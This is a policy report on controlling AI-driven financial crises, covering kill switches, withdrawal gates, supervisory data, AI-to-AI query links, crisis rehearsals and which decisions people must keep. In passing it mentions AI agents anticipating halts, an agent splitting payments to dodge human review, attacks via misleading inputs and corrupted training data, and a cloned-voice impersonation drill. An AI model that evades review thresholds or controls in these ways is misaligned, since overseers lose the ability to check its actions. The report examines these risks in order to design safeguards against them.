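A kill switch is a control that stops an automated system or cancels its orders. The American rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that look like mistakes or exceed preset financial limits, and requires their chief executives to certify the controls every year. European Union rules, in force since 2018 and inherited by Britain, more explicitly require a kill switch. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, on every exchange it uses, and exchanges must be able to cancel them if the firm can't.

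These rules cover trading in shares, bonds and similar instruments, so they do not apply to a company's AI agent that moves bank deposits. A kill switch also can't reverse a completed trade or an instant payment that has already reached another bank. Preset limits on the total an agent can send are therefore more useful than a fast kill switch.

### Freezing withdrawals

A fund gate limits how much investors can take out in a given period. Suppose a £1bn property fund pays out at most 5% each quarter, and its investors ask for 20%. Each receives a quarter of what they requested. The fund has to sell only £50m of buildings, which avoids a fire sale. But an investor who needs £100,000 next quarter will ask for £400,000. If every investor does this, requests rise to 80% and each receives a sixteenth of what they requested. The manager can no longer tell how many people really want to leave.

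Gates can have a magnet effect too. From 2014, American rules let certain money market funds, which many companies use like bank accounts, impose gates once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020 investors withdrew faster from the funds that were closer to 30%, although no fund imposed a gate. The SEC abolished the arrangement in 2023.

The timing of a limit on bank withdrawals matters as much as its size. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a limit already in force that lets only 20% of depositors withdraw cuts the small bank's run threshold from 0.83 to 0.17. That is far below the bank's strength of 0.72, so depositors have no reason to run. If they expect the limit to start tomorrow, they can all still withdraw today, and the risk of being unable to withdraw later gives them another reason to hurry.

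A daily withdrawal limit could also keep the large bank from running out of cash during the eleven hours that officials need. If each uninsured customer can withdraw at most 20% of their balance in a day, no more than $14bn of the $70bn can leave, even if software sends every order in the first minute. The bank has $15bn of cash. The limit would make it harder for customers to pay large bills. A company that needs 30% of its balance for wages on Friday would have to borrow the rest or keep its money elsewhere.

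Freezing one bank can start runs at others. The frozen bank's customers still have bills to pay, so they draw on their accounts at other banks. Depositors at similar banks also wonder whether theirs will be next. Something similar happened to British property funds after the vote to leave the European Union. Standard Life suspended withdrawals from its fund on 4 July 2016, and within two days at least five other managers had done the same.

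On 14 February 1933, Michigan's governor closed the state's banks, and people and companies withdrew cash from banks in other states to replace the money they couldn't reach. Most US states had restricted withdrawals by early March, when President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. A national bank holiday like this stops money moving from weak banks to strong ones, but it also stops wages and other ordinary payments.

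European Union law now gives authorities a narrower power to suspend a failing bank's payments until midnight at the end of the next business day. That is longer than eleven hours, but an AI agent watching for signs of strain could withdraw money from similar banks within seconds of the announcement. Officials should decide what support those banks will have before suspending the first bank's payments.

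### How well these tools would work against AI

Automatic halts can keep up with automated trading on one exchange or a few linked exchanges. The S&P 500 updates every second, and in March 2020 one halt began a second after the market opened. Markets without automatic halts are the larger weakness. In *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned that AI could spread fast, automated trading to less liquid assets. Circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private markets, markets split among many venues, and over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal directly with each other. An over-the-counter market may have no single price to measure a fall from and no central system that can stop every trade. Investors trade most gilts over the counter, and in 2022 the Bank of England calmed that market by buying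 gilts.

Another gap is that coordinated rules do not apply in American markets before the main session opens, as the trading firm Optiver points out in *Market-wide circuit breakers*. Optiver wants halts in shares and futures to match at those hours too. An AI agent that trades through the night would make the need for matching halts more urgent.

Danielsson points out that firms can't simply turn off systems they depend on. Suppose an AI system checks 40,000 payments an hour for fraud, and the bank's staff can check 2,000. If the bank switches the system off, it must either delay 38,000 payments an hour or send them unchecked. Customers whose payments are delayed may conclude that the bank has run out of cash. Danielsson adds that AI systems at different institutions interact, and that a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents. The flash crash is evidence for this, because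 firms that stopped trading to protect themselves left other investors without buyers. He also warns that AI systems may anticipate halts and adapt to them.

A firm can rely less on a single off switch by restricting a faulty AI system in stages. It could first block new sales of one asset, then cut the system's limits, then require a person to approve each action, and disconnect the system only if those steps fail. A bank would learn more about how much it depends on its payment-checking system by switching it off for one quiet afternoon than it could from a written plan.

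The Bank of England is interested in market-wide limits. In June, Breeden said the Bank's work on simulated markets could explore whether authorities need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank has not yet proposed such guardrails.

Such a limit would be hard to design. Suppose 40 firms use one model, and a fault makes 30 of them sell while the other ten buy. Banning the model would also remove the ten buyers, so a cap on sales would do less damage. The authority would have to know which firms use the model. European rules require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order, but not the supplier's AI model that the algorithm uses. Officials would also have to tell a fault from a correct response to bad news, which would be difficult because many systems would sell at once in both cases.

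### Who should hold each switch

Whoever is in charge of halting trading, withdrawals or a faulty AI system needs to see the problem, have the legal power to act and be able to act in time. The table shows a suggested arrangement based on the cases above.

| What to stop | Who should hold the switch | Evidence for using it | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in a market | The exchange, through automatic rules | A large fall, or a sudden shortage of buy orders | A fixed time has passed and an auction finds a price |
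| One firm's system | Automatic limits, plus a duty officer outside the trading desk | Orders above a limit, or more orders leaving than customers placed | Staff have found the fault and checked the firm's positions |
| One AI model across many firms | The market regulator, with exchanges and firms carrying out its order | The same unexplained behaviour at several firms that use the model | The supplier has explained the fault and a few firms have tested the repair |
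| Withdrawals from a fund | The fund's managers, under published rules | Requests exceed what the fund can sell at fair prices | The fund has a reliable valuation and enough cash |
| Withdrawals from a bank | The resolution authority, or the government for a national closure | The bank cannot pay, and help will not arrive in time | The bank has a loan, a buyer or a guarantee |

The duty officer should be able to stop a system without calling the chief executive. If stopping it by mistake costs $1m in lost business and a fault like Knight's costs $460m, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above about one in 460. An officer who fears blame for a false alarm will wait for much stronger evidence, so the firm should say in advance that it accepts some false alarms.

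Restarting needs as much planning as stopping. After March 2020, CME agreed to reopen share-index futures five minutes before shares, so that investors would have some idea of prices before the main auctions. Knight's engineers assumed that an older version of their software was safe, and other firms should not do the same. AI systems that share a model should return a few at a time with small limits. If the repair had failed and all 40 firms switched their systems back on in the same second, they could repeat the original fall.

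Roosevelt's reopening of the banks in 1933 is still a good example of how to end a halt on withdrawals. While the banks were closed, Congress passed an emergency law and examiners sorted the sound banks from the rest. The first sound banks reopened on 13 March, a week after the closure began, and by the end of the month the public had returned about two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn during the panic. Cyprus closed its banks for nearly two weeks in March 2013 and reopened them with a limit of €300 a day on cash withdrawals. It removed its last controls on moving money two years later.

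## Monitoring, communication with firms and crisis rehearsals

Officials who can act faster have less need to halt anything. In the earlier example, they took two hours to notice the withdrawals and six to agree on a loan. Better data can help them notice withdrawals sooner, and preparation and practice can help them agree on a loan faster.

### What supervisors see each day

American supervisors get their most detailed figures on banks' cash from form FR 2052a. According to the Federal Reserve's *FR 2052a Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report*, the largest banks file it every business day and many others with at least $100bn of assets file it monthly. The Fed can ask monthly filers for more frequent data during stress. Silicon Valley Bank was a monthly filer. Daily filers have until 3pm Eastern time, according to Perficient's *Seven federal regulatory reports banks and BHCs with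 10 to 100 billion*. If the large hypothetical bank filed at 3pm and then began losing $10bn an hour, its $15bn of cash would be gone by about 4.30pm, almost a day before its next report was due.

European rules are also slow by this standard. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing large banks in the euro area, has acknowledged that outflows were "much faster than had previously been considered". In draft guidance (2026), the SRB expects banks to be able to update their liquidity figures within 24 hours, according to KPMG's *Liquidity and funding in resolution* (2026). The draft would also cut the maximum length of the fast-moving crisis that banks plan for from three months to one. AFME, a trade body for banks, called the draft too prescriptive and asked the SRB to review its new expectations for intraday data.

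The Basel Committee's *The 2023 banking turmoil and liquidity risk* (2024) suggests that supervisors consider weekly monitoring in normal times and daily or even intraday monitoring under stress. The committee, which sets global standards for banks, also recognised that suddenly asking a bank for more data may signal that the bank is in trouble. Supervisors could avoid sending that signal by demanding hourly figures from every large bank on a dozen random days a year, so that a real request would look like another drill.

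A bank's total cash can also be misleading. In March 2023, clearing houses and the banks that handled Credit Suisse's payments demanded more money in advance. Other banks delayed their payments to Credit Suisse, which kept paying on time to avoid looking weak. The Basel Committee reports that these extra needs were almost as large as the total net withdrawals that the 30-day liquidity rule assumed for the main operating bank. Some of the group's cash was also stuck in subsidiaries. To calculate time to exhaustion, supervisors should therefore ask how much cash each legal entity can use that day.

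Central banks run the main systems for large payments, so they already have a faster source of data. Researchers used records from these systems to trace the runs of March 2023, but only afterwards. A live alert could warn officials when a bank's net payments to other banks reach $2.5bn in fifteen minutes. In a run of $10bn an hour, this would cut detection from two hours to fifteen minutes, and the central bank wouldn't have to ask the bank for anything. A customer paying for a large takeover could also trigger the alert, so someone would need to check the cause.

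### Gaps between authorities, and a register of AI systems

Authorities know much less about funds and other non-banks than about banks, though non-banks hold 51% of the world's financial assets, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026). The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market* reports that US authorities can identify private credit funds in regulatory filings only by matching names.

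The law can also stop authorities from combining what they know. Suppose a hedge fund borrows £5bn from a bank in each of four countries. Each country's supervisor sees only the £5bn loan from its own bank, not the £20bn total. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, has set up a task force on such problems. The FSB (2025) asked the task force to explore whether and how authorities could share data to reduce serious threats, starting with funds that borrow to trade government bonds.

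Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a technical solution, federated learning. Each authority trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. The authorities then combine these into one model. Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre, they say it is practically impossible to reconstruct the underlying data from the parameters. This is too confident, because Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that training data can sometimes be recovered from shared updates. Federated learning also wouldn't reveal the fund's £20bn of loans on the night the fund failed. The four supervisors would need a legal agreement to exchange that figure in an emergency.

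Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a register in which firms document every AI system they use in critical functions. It would record what type of system each division uses, who supplied it and how the firm or supplier trained it. Since 2025, firms in the European Union have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which covers some of this information but doesn't show what each system is allowed to do.

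In a crisis, the most useful entries in the register would be how much money each system can move in an hour without approval and a phone number for someone who can stop it. If 40 firms each let an agent built on the same model move £50m an hour, supervisors would know in advance that one fault could move £2bn in an hour. Firms would have to update the register whenever they changed an agent's permissions. The register would still leave out bank customers' own agents, unless banks recorded which customers had given an agent access to their accounts.

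Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also wants authorities to map the financial system's dependence on AI suppliers. But he warns them in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) not to favour a small set of approved suppliers, because more firms would then depend on the same ones.

### AI tools for authorities

According to Adrian, supervisors in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan are among those that use machine learning or language analysis to spot unusual patterns and emerging risks. In *AI and Central Banking*, Barr (2025) said the Federal Reserve had used generative AI mainly for writing, coding and research, and was still exploring how it could help with financial stability and supervision. The Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, has since announced a task force on AI and similar technologies. Judge (2026), in *The AI Threat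 to Financial Stability*, criticised the announcement for not mentioning financial stability.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that authorities are losing an arms race with private firms. A commercial system from a foreign supplier might leak confidential data, and building an advanced system could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They favour working with domestic suppliers. Their cost estimate is relevant to an authority that wants to simulate the whole financial system, but an alert for unusual payments needs only ordinary statistics and access to the data, so a small authority could build one now.

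Adrian warns that relying too much on automated tools could create blind spots during stress. An authority can test for this by switching the tools off during a rehearsal and seeing whether staff can still work out which bank is in trouble.

### How AI-to-AI links would work

Danielsson and Uthemann's most ambitious proposal is an AI-to-AI link, a channel through which an authority's AI system would query those of firms and other authorities. It would work in five steps:

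1. Officials choose a possible measure, such as lending to funds against gilts.
2. The authority's system describes the market conditions and the measure to each firm's system, and asks what the firm would buy, sell or withdraw.
3. It adds up the answers and estimates how they would change prices and the supply of cash.
4. It sends the new conditions back to the firms' systems and asks again.
5. It repeats this until the answers stop changing, and then tests another measure.

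Repetition matters because firms react to one another. Suppose a shock makes funds sell £8bn of gilts, and each £1bn of sales lowers prices enough to force another £0.5bn. If the central bank lends to the funds, each £1bn of sales forces only £0.2bn more.

| Rounds of questions | Total sales without the loans | Total sales with the loans | Apparent benefit of the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8bn | £8bn | None |
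| 2 | £12bn | £9.6bn | £2.4bn |
| 5 | £15.5bn | £10bn | £5.5bn |
| Until answers stop changing | £16bn | £10bn | £6bn |

Officials who stopped after two rounds would see less than half the benefit of lending. If each £1bn of sales forced more than £1bn of further sales, the total would keep growing, which would itself be a useful warning.

No authority has announced a working link of this kind. Danielsson and Uthemann call such a link technically straightforward, and it probably is, since banks' computers already exchange data with supervisors. Project Logos will simulate AI investors, but its published plan doesn't include connecting to firms' own systems.

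### Problems with the links

Firms may have reasons to answer dishonestly. If a fund expects the central bank to lend once firms' planned sales exceed £10bn, it could report £1bn of sales when it intends only £200m. A bank that fears closer supervision might hide its plans to withdraw money. The authority could compare each firm's answers with what the firm did the next time prices fell. Most falls would be mild, though, so a firm could build up a record of accurate answers and still mislead officials in a crisis.

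Honest answers can also be wrong. Repeated questions would show a firm what the others planned and so correct its mistakes about them, but they would not correct its mistakes about what it would do itself. New instructions could change how its AI system trades, and a finance director might override the system. The authority would need to query the system with the firm's current instructions and ask the person in charge when they would overrule it.

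The link would be an attractive target because it would carry many firms' plans. A thief who learned that funds were about to sell £8bn of gilts could sell first. Danielsson lists several ways to attack AI systems, including misleading inputs and corrupted training data, and says that no comprehensive defence exists. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that AI can turn a weakness in widely shared software into a threat to the whole system. Firms could limit the damage by answering from a separate copy of their system that cannot trade.

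Even a secure link might start the run it was meant to prevent. If officials ask about closing the gilt market tomorrow, every firm's system learns that they are considering it. Sending the combined answers back gives all the firms the same information, which in Danielsson and Uthemann's own model can make a run possible at a bank that would otherwise be safe. Authorities could hide their intentions by asking every day about many measures, most of which they had no plans to use, but firms would still all receive the same combined answers.

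Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that when an AI system causes harm, it can be difficult or impossible to tell whether the firm, its supplier, an executive or the developers are to blame. If the authority were linked to the firm's system, it too could be to blame. A question from the authority about an unannounced measure might also count as inside information and force the firm to stop trading the assets concerned.

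These problems are much smaller when the questions concern a hypothetical crisis and markets are calm. An authority could start with such questions at a few volunteer firms and check whether the answers are good before using a link to make live decisions. The IMF's *Old Laws for New Machines* (2026) supports more modest access, with regulators able to audit AI decisions even when the code is proprietary.

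### The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario

The Bank of England (2024) has already run a slower version with people, asking about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, how they would respond to the same imaginary shock. The entities that took part accounted for more than 60% of gilt trading in 2023. The Bank also spoke to about 20 other firms.

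In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hit markets over ten business days. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, a hedge fund defaulted, and corporate bonds fell sharply. In the first round, firms worked out their losses and said what they would do. Officials added up the answers, looked for contradictions and made conditions worse to reflect what the firms planned to do. In the second round, they asked firms how their responses would change.

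The Bank of England announced the exercise in June 2023 and started the first round in November. Firms had until January 2024 to answer, according to the Bank's *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario*. The final report came out in November 2024, so it took a year to simulate two weeks of a crisis.

Funds, insurers and pension schemes faced £94bn of margin calls, which are demands for cash or collateral when prices move against a borrower or trader. They met most of the calls by pledging assets. The gilt market coped, partly because the funds at the centre of the 2022 crisis now held much larger reserves. But investors tried to sell far more sterling corporate bonds than buyers would take, and prices would have had to fall rapidly.

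The most useful finding for crisis planners was that some firms badly misjudged one another. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo, which is borrowing against their bonds, for at least some urgent needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund that none of the participating banks would have given extra repo. In a real crisis, a fund that was refused might have to sell bonds instead, at the same time as others that had made the same mistake.

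Other expectations were too high. The typical bank or broker that deals directly with clearing houses expected them to demand nine times as much extra initial margin, a deposit against future losses, as the clearing houses themselves expected to demand. Those firms might hoard cash they did not need. An official who spotted either kind of error during a crisis could correct it with a few telephone calls.

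The results also went out of date quickly. The exercise used hedge funds' positions from October 2023, when they were lending cash in the gilt repo market. A year later they were borrowing about £50bn. The Bank of England estimated that the same shock, with banks cutting repo lending to hedge funds by a tenth, could then cause up to £5bn of extra gilt sales. This would more than double the sales in the original exercise and use up banks' remaining capacity to buy gilts. Such a large change within a year is a strong argument for a faster method, with or without AI-to-AI links.

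Firms in the exercise also had no money at stake, and each step lasted a day, so it could not show what would happen if withdrawals took two hours. A second exercise, on private markets, is further from that kind of crisis because its scenario is a five-year recession (Bank of England, *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2026). The Bank expects to publish the results in early 2027.

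### A digital twin of the financial system

In June, Breeden suggested that central banks could use a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system, to simulate how participants in the financial system interact. A central bank would load the twin with firms' positions, debts and likely responses, then test a measure thousands of times overnight. The bank would not have to ask firms anything during the crisis, so it would not reveal what officials were considering.

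Nobody has yet built a digital twin of a whole financial system that officials could rely on in a crisis. The BIS led a project that tested the idea for climate risk. *FABS* (Leung, Guo and Luk, 2025), an academic conference paper, presents a framework for simulating financial systems driven by AI.

A twin's accuracy would depend on its information about firms. One built on the October 2023 data would have treated hedge funds as lenders a year later, when they were large borrowers. A twin would also need a rule for how each firm behaves, and the exploratory scenario showed that firms can be wrong about how they themselves will behave. Designers could test a twin by loading it with positions from the day before the tax cuts of September 2022 and checking whether it predicts that pension funds' LDI funds would sell gilts within days. They already know the outcome of that episode, so they should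 also test the twin on smaller episodes that they did not study while building it.

### Rehearsing a two-hour crisis

In October 2014 the heads of the American and British finance ministries, central banks and regulators met in Washington to practise handling the failure of a large international bank. In January 2019, authorities from eight Nordic and Baltic countries spent two days simulating a regional crisis. Both exercises brought together people who would have to cooperate in a real crisis, but neither required them to finish within two hours.

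Suppose customers start withdrawing $7.5bn an hour from the large hypothetical bank at 3am on a Tuesday. Its $15bn of cash will last until 5am. It can borrow $60bn against the collateral it has already pledged. The aim of the rehearsal is to deliver the first part of that loan before the cash runs out.

| Time | Step | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00am | Withdrawals begin | $15bn |
| 3.15am | An automatic alert wakes the duty officers | $13.1bn |
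| 3.25am | Everyone whose consent is needed has joined a call | $11.9bn |
| 3.45am | Officials approve the loan | $9.4bn |
| 4.15am | The money arrives | $5.6bn |

Contact lists are the easiest part to improve. If four officials must all agree, and each has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance of reaching all four is only 66%. Giving each a deputy who is just as likely to answer raises it to 96%. Both figures assume that people miss calls for unrelated reasons, which would not be true if the telephone network failed, so the list should include a second way to reach them. A list of contacts at firms could sensibly start with Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which Breeden cites as a way for authorities and industry to coordinate during disruption.

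A deputy is useful only if they have the legal power to act. To avoid the shortage of voters that the Fed faced over Bear Stearns, each authority should write down who can approve a loan, up to what amount, and what happens if that person can't be reached. The finance ministry should do the same for guarantees. Some powers can't be delegated without a change in the law, and a rehearsal is a good way to identify them.

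Lawyers can draft the loan agreement, the request for a guarantee and the public statement in advance, leaving only names, amounts and dates to fill in. The statement should cover what the central bank has done and when the borrowing bank's customers can next make payments. Authorities should publish it in a form that firms' AI systems can read, with a digital signature so that the systems can reject forgeries. Officials also need to verify callers. Rehearsal organisers could test this by having an actor phone in, using a cloned voice of the borrowing bank's chief executive, to ask for the loan to be cancelled, and checking whether anyone rings back on a listed number.

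Rehearsals should include a real transfer of money, even if it is only $1m. The Basel Committee found that a lack of operational preparation was a major reason some American banks struggled to raise cash in March 2023. A transfer would expose an expired password or a closed payment system, which a discussion would probably miss.

Someone also has to be available at all hours. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one desk staffed at all times takes four or five people working normal hours, and probably six after allowing for holidays and training. Three desks would need about 18. A small authority may prefer an automatic alert and a rota of staff who can log in from home within ten minutes, but it should test this arrangement at 3am without telling staff the date.

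At 3am in New York it is usually 8am in London and late afternoon in Tokyo, so the bank's overseas subsidiaries could face withdrawals before most American officials wake up. Foreign supervisors, who may already be at work, might then stop those subsidiaries from sending cash to the parent. The rehearsal should include at least one of these supervisors and require a decision on how much cash can cross the border.

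### Scoring the rehearsal

The main score is the time to exhaustion minus the response time. In the timetable above, this is 120 minutes minus 75, or 45 minutes to spare. An independent observer should record when each step ends, because participants tend to remember being faster than they were.

Authorities should avoid averaging separate marks into one grade. Agence Europe's *SRB guidance for banks on resolvability self-assessment* describes a standard SRB questionnaire with which banks assess themselves in seven areas, including liquidity, governance and communication. The questionnaire is a helpful checklist for planning, but a team that scored full marks in six areas would still lose the bank if it could not send the loan.

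Organisers should not judge teams on speed alone, because teams would learn to approve every loan. In some rehearsals the bank should be insolvent, and in others the alert should be false. If four out of ten rehearsals call for a refusal, a team that lends within 75 minutes every time meets the speed target but makes four bad loans. The organisers should not tell participants which type of rehearsal they are facing.

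The slowest step shows what to fix next. If approval takes 50 minutes instead of 20, the loan still arrives with 15 minutes to spare, but if the transfer also takes an hour instead of 30 minutes, the loan arrives 15 minutes too late. The authority should repeat the rehearsal after fixing the problem, and again whenever key staff change.

### Coordination across borders

International bodies are better at preparing for this kind of crisis than at managing it. The FSB can compare countries' rules and recommend changes, but it can't lend money or order a country to share data. In June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for firms that adopt AI, according to Breeden. The Basel Committee (2026), whose decisions have no legal force, agreed in May to consider whether its 2008 liquidity principles need updating.

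In June, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, including in finance. They also encouraged their cyber experts to share more information. This work could produce the contacts and agreements that officials would need if a crisis broke overnight. It does not yet give them a common procedure for a run driven by AI agents, and the leaders did not ask for one in their statement.

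Central banks can send money across borders through swap lines. One central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for the other's currency, and they reverse the exchange later. Until then, the second central bank can lend the foreign currency to its own banks. Swap lines are useful because a central bank can create only its own money. If a British bank's customers withdraw $10bn, the Bank of England can lend it pounds at once, but the bank still has to find dollars.

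The Federal Reserve has permanent swap lines with the central banks of Britain, the euro area, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. On Sunday 19 March 2023, the day UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse, the six central banks announced that they would offer dollars through these lines daily instead of weekly. This was quick and well coordinated by the standards of 2023, but a bank that missed one day's offer would still have had to wait for the next, which is too long if it will run out of dollars in two hours. Central banks could keep some foreign currency ready to lend in the meantime, and rehearse drawing on a swap line outside normal hours.

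## Deciding which choices people must keep

In the rehearsal timetable, officials spent 20 minutes approving a loan. Software could approve it, or cut off a struggling bank, in under a second. Such decisions range from easily reversible to permanent, so firms and authorities need to decide beforehand which ones a person must make.

### Approval, supervision and limits

A firm can put a human in the loop to approve each action, or on the loop to supervise. It can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum of $10m a day to three named accounts. Software then enforces them even if everyone is asleep.

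Supervision works only if the person can react before the damage becomes serious. If an agent starts sending $20m a minute to the wrong accounts, and its supervisor takes four minutes to notice and three to stop it, $140m will go astray. A limit of $2m a minute would reduce that to $14m. A firm can set the limit by dividing the largest mistake it can tolerate by the time its staff take to react. It should measure that time in a drill rather than assume it, since Knight Capital's staff needed 45 minutes.

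Limits have a different weakness, because people set them before they know what a crisis will look like. A cap of $10m a day also stops a company from paying $12m in wages.

### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose a bank's AI agent prepares payments to other financial firms, and an employee must approve each one. She needs five minutes per payment to check that the bank owes the money, the recipient is correct and the payment won't leave the bank short of cash. On a normal day the agent sends her 12 payments an hour, the most she can check.

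A run begins one morning, and from 10am the agent sends her 600 payments an hour, which leaves her six seconds for each. If she keeps checking them properly, 588 will be waiting by 11am, and she will need another 49 hours to clear those. Other banks will notice the missing payments and may conclude that her bank has run out of cash. The bank would need 50 people to keep up, so within a few minutes she starts approving payments without reading them. The bank's records will show that a person approved all 600, although the agent made almost every decision.

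The bank could give the reviewer time to use her judgement by sending her fewer payments. If 12 of the 600 payments exceed $50m, she has five minutes for each of those, and software can release the others within an hourly cap. The bank should apply the $50m threshold to the total paid to each recipient, because the agent could otherwise avoid her review by splitting $60m into two payments of $30m.

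A bank can test whether human approval still works by hiding ten false payments among the real ones an employee reviews, and blocking any that she approves. If she catches nine on a quiet morning but only two in a rehearsal of a bank run, the bank shouldn't count her approval as a safeguard in a crisis.

### The case for human judgement in a crisis

In finance, wrong-way risk usually means that a borrower owes a lender the most when the borrower is least able to pay. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the term to AI, which may be least reliable when the decision matters most. Suppose, for example, that a firm makes one important decision a day for 1,000 days, one of which falls in a crisis, and that a wrong decision costs £1m on an ordinary day and £1bn in the crisis.

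| Who decides | Right on ordinary days | Right in the crisis | Expected cost over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 99% | 50% | £510m |
| People | 90% | 70% | £400m |
| AI on ordinary days, people in the crisis | 99% | 70% | £310m |

The AI system is right almost 99% of the time, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but about 98% of the expected cost of using the system comes from a single day.

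The assumption that AI does badly in a crisis has some support. Each crisis differs from the ones in the training data, and a firm may not use all the data it has. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, noted that Long-Term Capital Management's risk calculations left out earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987. He also described a well-known error in image recognition. Researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for anyone to see, and a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices could likewise turn a trading model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

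Past data also predict poorly how officials will react. A system that learned from Lehman Brothers' failure would have predicted no help in October 2008, when the American government put money into nine large banks. Many human investors misjudged Lehman too, so this is a weak reason to prefer human traders. It is a better reason for officials to make the authorities' decisions themselves, because they know what they are willing to do.

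Some decisions need legitimacy as well as accuracy. Closing a bank can wipe out its shareholders and commit public money. Voters can remove a minister who does this badly, and courts can review an official's reasons. This accountability would remain a reason to leave such decisions to people even if AI became better than them at predicting which banks will fail.

### How people fail in a crisis

The 70% in the table may overstate how well people do. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors panicked with no AI agents involved, and the finance professionals in the herding experiment followed the crowd more often than the language models did under their original instructions.

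People also defer to machines, even when they have plenty of time. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting based on data from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. Managers and prosecutors believed the system over the postmasters. Challenging an AI system's assessment of a bank will be even harder for an official who has only twenty minutes. Hall warned that when a trading signal suddenly changes, a person would struggle to tell a model's error from real information hidden in prices.

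Officials often decide late. In the 1980s, American regulators kept hundreds of insolvent savings institutions open, hoping they would recover, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124bn. Congress responded in 1991 by setting a deadline. Once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or justify another course. The law leaves the choice to people but stops them from postponing it indefinitely. The deadline didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital looked healthy until the run.

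These failures suggest giving people fewer decisions, better information and a deadline. People also need practice. If AI makes every ordinary decision for ten years, the firm's staff may forget how to make a difficult one. The failures don't show that AI would do better in a crisis, and nobody has measured how accurate people or AI are in one.

### Breeden's statement and the pressure to remove people

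In June 2026, Breeden told a European Central Bank conference that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". She said regulators had not designed their rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed.

She is right about the volume of decisions, as the employee with 600 payments an hour shows. But she was talking about approval for *all* actions, so her statement is not an argument against requiring it for a few large ones. She was also making a forecast, and only 2% of the British firms that answered the detailed survey gave agents broad autonomy. In a separate survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents were using agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls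 on agentic AI in finance*.

Competition could make the forecast come true. Hall argued in 2024 that investors move their money to whoever performs best, so where AI outperforms human traders, the humans will lose their capital and leave the market. He had watched this happen in trading on American employment figures. Traders raced to react to them by hand early in his career, but he said no sensible person now expects to make steady profits that way.

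The cost of keeping people is also easier to see than the benefit. Suppose that waiting for approval costs the £1bn fund 0.01% of the value of each trade, and that the fund trades the equivalent of its whole portfolio 50 times a year. Approval then costs £5m a year, which investors will notice, while the crisis in which a person prevents a disaster may not come for decades.

Firms have their own reasons to be careful, because a faulty agent can ruin them. Hall thought that trading firms were rightly cautious, and described a safer practice in which they use neural networks to find trading signals but place orders through simpler, more predictable programs. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders interviewed in November thought the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would protect their jobs for a while,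 though they have an obvious interest in believing this.

Firms have little reason to slow down on their own when speed helps them and harms everyone else. When Archegos failed, the banks that were slowest to sell lost billions. A bank that makes its AI agent wait for approval before selling a failing client's shares could lose money in the same way. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every firm to pause for the same time, but the rule would have to apply to foreign competitors too.

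### A decision table for firms and authorities

The table suggests how to divide five decisions. The percentages are examples that each firm would need to adjust.

| Action | Can it be reversed? | Time available | Who decides | Automatic limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing a portfolio | Yes, for the cost of trading | Hours to days | The agent, under rules that managers set | 1% of the portfolio an hour and 5% a day | The agent stops at the limit |
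| Withdrawing credit lines | On paper, but the borrower may fail first | Minutes to hours | The bank's duty credit officer | The agent may cut a line by 10% a day, if the contract allows | The rest of the line stays open while a deputy is called |
| Mass selling | No, and it may force others to sell | Minutes to hours | The firm's head of risk or a deputy | 5% of the market's usual daily trading | The agent sells only enough to meet payments due that day |
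| Emergency lending | The borrower can repay, but departed depositors keep their cash | Minutes to hours | Officials approve banks and collateral beforehand; a duty official can block a loan | The collateral's value after the haircut | An approved bank gets enough to last until morning; others get nothing until an official decides |
| Closing a bank | Hardly ever | Until its cash and loans run out, ideally overnight | The resolution authority, with any consents the law requires | None; software may only prepare the documents | A deputy with the legal power decides, and lending continues up to its limit |

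These rules apply every day. A firm that planned to hand decisions back to people "in a crisis" would first have to recognise that one had started, which took supervisors hours or days in past runs. A limit on the size of an action doesn't require that judgement, and the agent will rarely reach it on an ordinary day.

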